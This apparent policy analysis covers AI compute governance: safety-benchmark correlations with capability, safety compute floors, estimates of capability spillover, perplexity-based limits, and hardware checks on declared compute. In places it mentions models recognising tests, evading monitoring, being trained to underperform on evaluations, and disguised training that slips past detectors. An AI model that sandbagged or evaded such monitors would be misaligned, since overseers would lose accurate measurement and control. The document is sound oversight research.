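One way to avoid arguing about purposes is to measure safety and capability separately and check whether they are correlated. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried this with the benchmarks that researchers were using to measure safety. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination along which the models differed most. If Bᵢⱼ is model i's standardised score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight, then

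capability score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼBᵢⱼ

This number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' scores. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. They repeated the comparison with training compute for the 21 models they had estimates for.

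| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
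| GPQA | Difficult science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. The top five safety benchmarks in the table therefore correlated more strongly with general capability than capability benchmarks typically did with each other. GPQA is an especially clear case because researchers adopted it to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do, but a harder version is now standard evidence that reasoning training makes models more capable.

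On MT-Bench, some of the best base models, which had not been trained with RLHF, scored higher than many chat models. How highly people would rate an answer depended heavily on the strength of the underlying model, so a company could raise its "alignment" score simply by training a larger model.

Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability. They compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On a test of general knowledge, one measure had a correlation of 20.1 per cent with accuracy, and the other, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent. It is therefore risky to classify a project by its name or stated topic.

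The numbers are for models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, which were built before developers trained models to reason at length, so a regulator shouldn't apply them to the models of 2026. The method is easy to repeat with newer models.

### Why correlation doesn't measure spillover

Even up-to-date correlations wouldn't show how much capability a research project produces, because they compare different models. A regulator needs to know how one model changes when a company adopts the project's results.

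Suppose five models have capability scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and safety scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 100 per cent. One project then finds a technique that raises every model's safety score by 15 points without affecting capability. Another raises every capability score by 1 point without affecting safety. The models are still in the same order after either project, so the correlation is still 100 per cent, even though the first project had no capability spillover and the second improved only capability.

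The Brier score is a real example of the same problem. Ren and colleagues accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. It is misleading when they compare different models, because more accurate models get better scores. A project that improved a model's Brier score might therefore be genuine safety research, despite the correlation of 95.5 per cent.

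Safety research can still advance capabilities when its safety measure has a low correlation with general capability. More capable models in the study were more sycophantic, so general progress seems unlikely to reduce sycophancy. But researchers might reduce it by building a better reward model, which the company could then use to train models for mathematics and programming.

To measure a project's effect, a company could train two copies of a model with the same compute, use the project's findings in only one, and compare their capability scores. This would be expensive for a full-size model and would miss any later work the findings inspired. The correlations have a narrower use, which is to give an auditor good reason to ask for more when a company's only evidence of safety progress is a higher score on a test like TruthfulQA.

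### Publishing the research instead of judging it

Most research is likely to mix safety and capability work, so the AI Futures Project prefers a design for its 25 per cent safety floor that mostly avoids separating the two. It credits the idea to Evan Hubinger. A company may use the compute however it likes but must publish the code and the results. An auditor then checks whether the company has published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose.

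Publication is meant to change the company's incentives. A better training method makes the company's products better or cheaper, and it gives the company a lead over rivals that don't have the method. If the company develops the method on transparent compute, rivals get it too and the lead disappears, although the company has paid for all the chips. The company would therefore rather do its capability research elsewhere and use the transparent compute for safety.

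The reasoning is sound if most of a method's value comes from the lead it gives a company over its rivals. Suppose a new method would save a company $100 million a year in its own training and win another $300 million of business from rivals. Publication reduces its value from $400 million to $100 million. But under a floor, the company has to use the chips in the transparent class anyway, so their cost doesn't affect what it chooses to do with them. If the best safety project would be worth only $20 million to the company, capability research is still more profitable. Competition might lower the $100 million further by forcing companies to pass their savings on to customers. If it doesn't lower it enough, the rule has to rely on embarrassment and penalties, which publication makes more likely because anyone can see what the company did.

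The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, discusses a more radical plan in which companies would open nearly all their AI research to everyone. Outsiders could then object as soon as someone broke the spirit of a rule, so the rule's drafters wouldn't have to foresee every borderline case. Researchers at competing companies would be particularly good at spotting these violations. The blog calls checking compliance under such a plan almost trivial, but accepts that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

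Publishing only safety research limits those losses but doesn't eliminate them. Publication should make capability insights rarer, but each one would do more damage to a policy of slowing the field down, because it could speed up every company instead of only the one that found it. The AI Futures Project is less keen on leaking American methods when the United States is acting alone than under an international agreement, though it notes that this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal them anyway.

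Safety research may also become less relevant. If a company had to publish everything, it wouldn't want to use its production code or newest algorithms in safety experiments, because publication would reveal them. Researchers would work with older or simplified systems, and their results might not hold for the models that matter. Some results are also dangerous to publish. McAleer's competing agents would include some that are very good at deception, and the code for a monitoring system would help attackers avoid it.

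For these reasons the AI Futures Project would allow exceptions:

- A company publishes the results of every job on the transparent compute, and all the code except for categories approved beforehand, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
- Safety researchers can ask outside auditors to let them withhold more in a particular case.
- The auditors have full access to the original records and make sure that the company publishes any capability progress.

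The exceptions bring back some of the judgement that publication was supposed to replace, because an auditor has to decide whether a file contains capability progress before letting a company withhold it. Judging a few withheld files is still far less work than judging every experiment. A more basic problem is that the plan sets no deadline for publication. A company could publish a year late and keep its lead for most of the time that the lead was valuable.

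### Auditors who estimate the spillover

In the AI Futures Project's other option, auditors would judge the purpose of the research and estimate its spillovers. The research would stay private, and the regulator would adjust the floor according to the size of the spillovers. The project considers this option a competitive alternative.

Here researchers can work with the company's best models and newest code, and nothing leaks to rivals. The drawback is that an auditor has to estimate how much the research improves capabilities. Suppose a safety project uses 10 million chip-hours and its findings would make training 2 per cent more efficient. If the company uses 500 million chip-hours a year for training, the findings would save as much compute in a year as the project used. An auditor who put the gain at half a per cent would estimate the saving at only a quarter of the project's compute.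 Differences that small are hard to measure even after a company has adopted a method.

The company's researchers understand the findings best, but their employer would have a reason to play down the capability gains if large gains led to a stricter rule. An auditor would have to ask broad questions to discover what the researchers hadn't mentioned. METR's experience with a voluntary risk report in 2026 suggests this could be difficult. According to Planned Obsolescence, every question to the companies needed an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI, and METR couldn't just ask them to describe their training process in detail.

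Publication is the better default for research that doesn't depend on a company's secrets. Audited private research would suit projects that need the production model, as long as they remain a small enough minority for auditors to examine properly.

### From 5 to 25 per cent

Treating the spillover as a rate helps explain why the safety floor would start at about 5 per cent and rise to 25 per cent only later. The rate is the amount of capability research that would advance capabilities as much as one unit of safety research. The table shows how much capability research each floor would in effect add, as a percentage of the company's total compute.

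| Spillover rate | Added by a 5% safety floor | Added by a 25% safety floor |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 25% |

In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 per cent floor has spillovers equal to another 5 per cent of compute, a rate of 20 per cent. A 5 per cent floor would add the same amount if the company misused all of it. If the higher floor is to add no more than that, a regulator should be confident that the rate is at most about 20 per cent before raising the floor to 25 per cent. Even the assumed rate doubles the company's effective capability research from 5 to 10 per cent of its compute. At a rate of 50 per cent, the spillovers alone would be two and a half times as large as the permitted research.

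If a regulator requires at least 70 per cent of compute to serve customers and starts the safety floor at only 5 per cent, up to 25 per cent is left for capability research. To hold that research to 5 per cent from the beginning, the regulator would have to set the customer floor at 90 per cent and lower it as the safety floor rose.

The group would like governments and companies to pilot a safety floor of 5 to 20 per cent now. It expects this to have the greatest direct benefit of all its pilots. Nobody will know which exceptions to publication are workable until researchers have worked under them.

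### What companies report

Companies already make statements about safety compute, but the percentages are hard to compare. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it had at the time to an effort to control future superintelligent systems. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the company never kept the promise, that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that it disbanded the team in less than a year. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of its total compute as that total grew. If a company's compute tripled every year, 20 per cent of the original amount would be under 7 per cent of the total after one year and about 2 per cent after two.

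The 20 per cent that OpenAI announced for monitoring in August 2026 is relative to the compute used by the monitored work, not the company's total compute. If that work took 30 per cent of the total, monitoring would take another 6 per cent. OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training that month, and Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources towards safety. Stopping a training run frees many chips, but they add to safety research only if researchers have experiments ready to run on them.

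In the Stratechery interview, published in September, Brockman said of Astra that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". He gave no percentage and didn't define either term. The compute might include the RLHF that makes Astra pleasant to use and the monitoring of its training, or it might cover only research that OpenAI had no commercial reason to do. Brockman also said that OpenAI had assigned a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems, but that is a share of staff and can't be converted into an amount of compute.

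Later that month, Brockman called dividing up compute the hardest problem at OpenAI and said that he leaves decisions about research compute to other leaders, according to Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026). A safety floor would take part of that decision away from them. To check whether a company meets the floor, an auditor would need to know which total the company divides its safety compute by. If a company uses 60 per cent of its compute for research and development, experiments that use 10 per cent of all its compute use 17 per cent of its R&D compute. The company would also have to state the period the figure covers and list separately any monitoring and any safety training of models it releases, since including them could double the figure without any new experiments.

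## Estimating how much capability each class yields

An auditor could know exactly how many chip-hours a company gave to final training runs, experiments, safety research and customers without knowing how much capability each produced. A regulator needs at least a rough estimate to set a cap or a tax rate, and to notice when a class that seemed harmless is speeding up progress. Researchers have made useful estimates for training runs and for experiments as a whole, but the ranges are wide and some estimates depend on assumptions that other researchers dispute.

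### Why equal compute gives unequal capability

Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with models released a quarter later, but some research takes much longer to improve models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes its rapid pre-training gains in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. A regulator who cut research compute in January and saw no change by June would therefore learn very little about how much that compute contributes to capability.

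A training method discovered through research may also improve every model the company trains afterwards, while a final training run produces one model and perhaps a few variants.

The gains from compute and better methods also multiply. If a company uses four times as much compute for its next run, and its methods have become twice as efficient, the result is equivalent to using eight times as much compute with the old methods. More compute alone would have given a factor of four and better methods alone a factor of two, so part of the gain comes from combining them. Analysts usually handle this by counting doublings, which in this example attributes two of the three doublings to compute and one to methods.

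Finally, one company's progress may come from another company's compute. Denain and Wu note that ideas spread through publications, rumours and training on a rival's outputs. ChinaTalk reports IFP's attempt to quantify part of this. Based on past growth in capability with compute, the leading American companies' sixteenfold compute advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates, from little evidence, that Chinese developers recover half of that lead by training on American models' outputs. If that is right, about six months of Chinese progress comes from compute that is counted as American companies' compute.

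### Training compute and better methods

A model's capability is most clearly linked to the size of its training run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks at which an AI agent has a 50% success rate.

Whitfill and colleagues studied two families of open models, Llama 3.1 from Meta and Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family come mostly from compute. Doubling the training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37 per cent, and the relationship was roughly the same across both families and several benchmarks. It flattened slightly for the largest models. Some of this flattening went away when they corrected for Meta's use of the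 same amount of text to train its large and small models.

They used this relationship to work out how much of the growth in time horizons came from extra training compute, and attributed the rest to better methods, including post-training. They estimated that these methods cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of about 3.5 each year. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 2 to 37, because any error in the other quantities carries over into this estimate.

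If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of Epoch AI's range, compute accounts for about 55 per cent of the doublings and methods for 45 per cent. Across the interval, the share for methods could be anywhere from 31 to 71 per cent. A regulator can reasonably conclude that both matter a great deal, but cannot tell which matters more.

A recent disclosure from Anthropic suggests that methods matter a lot. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released this year, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

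However, dividing progress in this way doesn't show what would happen under a limit on compute, because companies find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, growth in compute causes all the progress, partly through larger training runs and partly through experiments.

### What a cut in experiment compute does

For the experiments, Whitfill and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of growth. If A is the efficiency of a company's methods and E is its experiment compute, then

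growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ describes how strongly progress depends on experiment compute, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Immediately after a cut in experiment compute, A hasn't changed, so only λ matters. A tenfold cut reduces the rate of progress to (1/10)^λ of what it was. The last column applies this reduced rate for a year to a company whose methods had been improving threefold a year.

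| λ | Rate of progress left after a tenfold cut | Improvement in methods over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.12-fold |
| 0.5 | 32% | 1.4-fold |
| 0.3 | 50% | 1.7-fold |

With λ at 1, progress falls in proportion to compute. A lower value is more likely if the company can drop its least promising experiments first, or if it would have learned much the same thing from many of the experiments it runs at the same time. Nobody has measured λ well. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI, but that is for λ divided by β. Both λ = 0.3 with β = 0.32 and λ = 1 with β = 1.05 fit it equally well, so a regulator can't use it to choose a row of the table.

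The table also omits several factors that could change the answer, including ideas from other companies, the delay before a new method reaches a finished model, and the people and AI agents who design the experiments. It treats all experiments as interchangeable, although the benefits of some methods become clear only at large scale, and a company under a tight cap might have to give up large-scale tests.

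Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the equation in an appendix. Their estimate for OpenAI puts about two-thirds of the weight on labour and one-third on experiment compute. With λ at 1 and the same staff, a tenfold cut in experiment compute would leave 47 per cent of the earlier rate instead of 10 per cent. But this assumes the cut doesn't affect labour. If AI agents do most of the research and run on the same restricted chips, the company loses labour as well as experiments, and the rate falls towards 10 per cent. A cap that covers agents could therefore reduce the rate much more than one of the same size that covers only experiments.

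Over longer periods β also matters, and it makes the effects of a limit set as a share of compute very different from those of a fixed cap. The next table uses λ = 0.5 and λ/β = 0.95, and assumes that the company's fleet triples every year and that the rule cuts experiment compute tenfold at the start. It shows how fast methods improve relative to the rate before the cut.

| | Experiments limited to a share of the fleet | Experiments under a fixed cap |
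|---|---|---|
| At the start | 32% | 32% |
| After 1 year | 44% | 27% |
| After 2 years | 58% | 23% |
| After 3 years | 71% | 21% |

Under the share limit, experiment compute keeps tripling from its lower level, and the company still has relatively easy ideas left to find, so progress speeds up again. In this model, the company stays about 2.1 years behind its old path in the long run, the time its fleet takes to grow tenfold. Under the fixed cap, it falls further behind every year because ideas keep getting harder to find and it has no additional compute to compensate.

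The OpenAI estimate also allows a rough comparison between two classes. A 10 per cent increase in training compute raises effective compute by 10 per cent, while a lasting 10 per cent increase in experiment compute eventually raises it by about 9.5 per cent. At OpenAI's 2024 spending levels, the extra training would have cost about $50 million and the extra experiments about $450 million, so a dollar spent on final training appears to add more than eight times as much effective compute as a dollar spent on experiments.

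Setting tax rates on that basis would be unwise. A company that believed the comparison would have moved money into final training runs until their advantage disappeared, but OpenAI spent nine-tenths of its research compute on other things. More likely, the comparison misses much of what the other research produces, such as synthetic data and preparation for later models.

### Better choice of experiments

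A cap on chip-hours doesn't limit how well a company uses them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured AI models' ability to choose good experiments, which researchers call taste. Its eight open-ended research tasks included selecting pre-training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100.

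Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budget, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model that matched that attempt with half the compute would score 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that.

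A fixed cap on research chips would become less restrictive as experiments became more efficient, because doubling their efficiency has the same effect as doubling the chips. At the recent pace of one doubling every three months, 50,000 chips would support as much experimentation after a year as 800,000 do now. Efficiency gains would offset a tenfold cut in chips in ten months, or in 17 if efficiency doubled only every five months. To hold the amount of useful experimentation steady, a regulator would have to halve the cap every three months. A fixed cap wouldn't keep progress at the regulator's chosen pace, but it would still slow the company down, because an unrestricted company would gain the same efficiency and have ten times the chips.

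The effect is probably smaller inside a real company. The tasks come with fast and reliable scores, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, efficiency fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Each model also had only one chip, so the test measures how quickly models learn from successive experiments, whereas companies run thousands in parallel. None of the 540 submitted solutions classified in the study contained a component new to the research literature. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

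The budget of 40 hours also excludes the compute that the model uses to think. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which at most $100 was for the H100 and the rest was for the AI agents. If a cap counts the agents' compute, as a cap on all R&D compute would, some of the apparent saving disappears. The agents' compute would matter less in large experiments, where the chips running the experiment cost far more than the agent that designed it. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think much longer between experiments, they estimated that it needed 28 per cent less experiment compute but cost 53 per cent more in total, though the result could be due to chance.

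A rule that keeps new models out of AI research addresses this problem more directly than a smaller cap does. On the recent trend, a nine-month-old model would use experiments about an eighth as efficiently as the newest one. That figure could be far off because the trend has lasted less than a year. Still, it suggests that the AI Futures Project's age limit and a cap on research compute would work better together than either alone.

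### Projected effects of compute limits

The AI Futures Project has simulated its 70 and 25 per cent floors in its model of AI progress, using the median assumptions of two of its forecasters. It assumed that the floors start when companies reach Automated Coder, and that capability research then gets the equivalent of 10 per cent of compute, including spillovers from safety research.

A company that reduces the share of its compute used for development from 60 per cent to an effective 10 per cent makes a sixfold cut. By the simple formula above, it would keep 17 per cent of its earlier rate of progress with λ at 1, 41 per cent at 0.5 and 58 per cent at 0.3. The group's simulation also accounts for AI systems speeding up research as they improve, so the size of the slowdown varies with capability. The group also considered starting before Automated Coder, which postpones Automated Coder itself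 but lengthens the dangerous period afterwards by less.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into the model, the probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which AI's improving research judgement is enough by itself to keep progress accelerating, rose from 51 to 88 per cent. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on their small tasks. If it does, a fixed limit on compute would gain less time than the group's earlier assumptions imply.

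Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite. In their model, experiment compute is the bottleneck, so AI researchers can't accelerate progress by themselves, however good they become. If the growth of R&D compute halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. If OpenAI's staff also keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the reduction shrinks only slightly, from 50 to about 45 per cent.

They applied this to a slowdown in spending rather than a legal limit. OpenAI's plans, as reported in 2025, were to grow its compute at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

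| Milestone | Effect of slower compute growth |
|---|---|
| Tasks of one month, half of them successful | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| Tasks of one month, 80% of them successful | 7 years later |
| Tasks of one week, half of them successful | 2 years later |
| The same, if extra compute brings diminishing returns | 7 years later |

The delays are longest for the hardest milestones, because a system reaches the easier ones before the slowdown begins. The last two rows show how sensitive the projection is to diminishing returns. Whitfill and colleagues saw only weak signs of them in the Llama and Qwen models, yet allowing for them adds five years.

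The projected dates are already doubtful. The projection assumes that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40 per cent acceleration in that measure in October 2024. METR's later findings at Anthropic also suggest that AI is speeding up its own development, which the projection rules out. The proportions may still be useful for a company whose research depends mainly on experiments. A regulator who doesn't know whether good AI researchers can make up for missing experiments should plan for the possibility that they can, and expect shorter delays than Whitfill and colleagues project.

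### Combined benchmark scores

Since nobody can predict the yield of a class reliably, a regulator will have to watch capability and correct the limits afterwards. The AI Futures Project suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index for this. As hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index uses item response theory, a method for putting models and benchmarks on one scale. In a common version of the method,

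expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer finds the values that best fit all known scores, so a model doesn't have to take every test, and harder benchmarks can replace ones that have become too easy.

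The index reflects everything that goes into the finished model, including reinforcement learning and thinking time. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models. A regulator watching the index would have noticed the change even if the rule's classes did not capture it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also compares the index with METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score, which is sensible because progress in one field alone can raise a single measure.

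Small changes in the index mean little. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. In TasteVal's data, the best models have recently gained about 4.6 points every three months, so the interval spans more than four months of progress. Comparisons between models evaluated on the same tests may be more precise, but a regulator who adjusted a cap every month would mostly be reacting to noise.

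The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably tell if a company had trained a model to do badly on the tests. They would fine-tune the model on AI research tasks to bring out what it can do, and have AI auditors search the company's research for signs of such training. The project would also keep some of the benchmarks private.

### Perplexity

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 uses a measure that requires no benchmark questions. A base model reads a text it hasn't trained on and, before each token, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity.

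If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83, and the log-perplexity is 1.04. The model's average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. If a better model gives the second token a probability of 1/2 and the others are unchanged, perplexity falls to 2.38 and log-perplexity to 0.87.

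Pachocki reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's main test data, which is its internal code. OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, companies would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not go past it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date.

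Perplexity is attractive because the same text can test models many years apart, whereas a benchmark that was difficult for GPT-3 is useless now. Perplexity also reflects both better methods and more compute, so it would detect an efficient training run that a FLOP limit would miss.

Comparing companies is harder, as Pachocki acknowledges. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief also says their scores are not directly comparable. Companies use different test data and split text into tokens differently. If another company's system split the same four-token text into three tokens, and its model gave the whole text the same probability of 1/64, the perplexity would be the cube root of 64, which is 4. That model would look much worse while predicting the text equally well. Mowshowitz is concerned that OpenAI's own curve may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A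 regulator could avoid the problem by testing every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. Pachocki also points out that no model can reach zero loss, because text is partly unpredictable, and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Close to that minimum, a tiny fall in loss could correspond to a large gain in capability.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but gave three objections to using loss as a limit. The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures, in which the index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

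| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is far more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

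Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. This is a serious weakness if the measure is used to set a binding limit, but less so if companies only publish it for information.

The third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier way to gain capability. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In its automated tests, models with more pre-training also had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes the comparison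 less certain. The limit would leave reinforcement learning unrestricted, and Anthropic relies heavily on it, so the limit would not favour other companies' methods over Anthropic's.

Kaplan would track loss together with capability after post-training, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. The table shows why loss and an index are more useful together. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell and the index rose by 10 points, so better pre-training probably explains much of that gain. The index rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 with no change in loss, so that gain must have come from reasoning training and longer thinking. If a company's new models showed this second pattern, a regulator would achieve little by tightening the limit on pre-training and should look instead at how the rule counts rollouts.

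## Checking that compute was used as declared

A regulator who limits capability research to 5 per cent of a company's compute has to start from the company's own records of which job used which chips. To rely on those records, an auditor needs to know whether the company declared all its compute, whether each job did what the company said it did, and whether each job belongs in the class the company chose for it. A company could pass the first two checks and still fail the third, for example by describing a capability experiment accurately but putting it in the safety class.

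*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem similarly. For undeclared compute, it distinguishes between unexplained use of known data centres and data centres that nobody knows about. For declared compute, it distinguishes between checking that a model came from the claimed computation and checking that the model, data and code comply with the rule.

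Hardware measurements can show how much computation took place and sometimes what kind, but not why it was done. The table shows which methods help with which question.

| Method | Is all compute declared? | Did the job run as declared? | Does it belong in its class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and chip readings | Partly | Partly | Only if the class depends on training or inference |
| Re-running samples | No | Yes | Partly, because it exposes code and data |
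| Compute accounting | Yes, for known chips | Only with other checks | No |
| Recording a cluster's traffic | Partly | Yes, combined with re-running | No |
| Cloud providers' records | Yes, for rented chips | Partly | Rarely |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Auditors inside the company | With technical help | Yes | Yes, by judgement |

### Telling training from inference

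In each training step, the chips run the model forwards on some data, work backwards to find how each weight contributed to the errors, and then update the weights. Inference needs only the forward run. Training therefore leaves several traces:

- Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data about their updates at every step, whereas a group of chips serving customers sends out little except text.
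- The weights in the chips' memory keep changing during training and stay the same during inference. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a secure processor beside each chip could save snapshots of its memory to compare with the declared job.
- Power use rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange data or update the weights.

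Numerical precision is a poor signal of whether chips are training a model or serving customers. Developers have often trained with 16-bit numbers and served customers with 8-bit ones, but they can use either format for both. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers. A power meter outside the chip also can't detect which format is in use, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026).

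Researchers tested several of the other signals in 2026. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp) used a probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson) also measured one H200, but compared the current with earlier recordings of the work the chip's operator had declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham) simulated a meter on the supply of a whole data centre, where training makes the power draw rise and fall about once a second.

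| Test | Ordinary training | Hardest disguised training | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected | Nobody must be able to tamper with the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra check | A single chip |
| Kimpson, one chip | At least 99.9% detected | At least 99.9% detected | Depends on complete and honest recordings |
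| Kimpson and colleagues, whole data centre | At least 96% detected in five minutes | At least 87% detected over a day | Simulated data only |

These are good results, but small error rates matter a great deal when the restricted class is small. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 98.9 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. Suppose it checks 100,000 chips, of which 5,000 are used for training. It would flag about 4,950 of the training chips and 2,900 of the others, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. An auditor who counted flags would put training at 7.9 per cent of the chips and accuse a compliant company of breaking a 5 per cent limit. Auditors can use flags to choose which jobs' records to inspect, but counting flags is a poor way to measure the size of a class.

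Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an auditor could monitor only a sample. The recordings are the larger weakness. If they leave out a legitimate kind of work, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly, but the auditor can at least see that something is wrong. If someone has corrupted them, the monitor can miss training without any sign of a fault. Auditors can test the monitor by running a job they know to be training. A working monitor flagged all of this training and a faulty one flagged only 0.17 per cent, although Kimpson found that such a test doesn't expose every corrupted recording.

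The data-centre meter would be the easiest to install, because it needs only a simple device on the incoming cable. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute reading, it would raise about three false alarms a day. Combining a day's readings into one observation reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent per observation. In small-scale training, the most effective way of disguising training increased the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. But the meter responds to a regular cycle, so other work with a similar cycle can also set it off.

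### Why reinforcement learning is harder to detect

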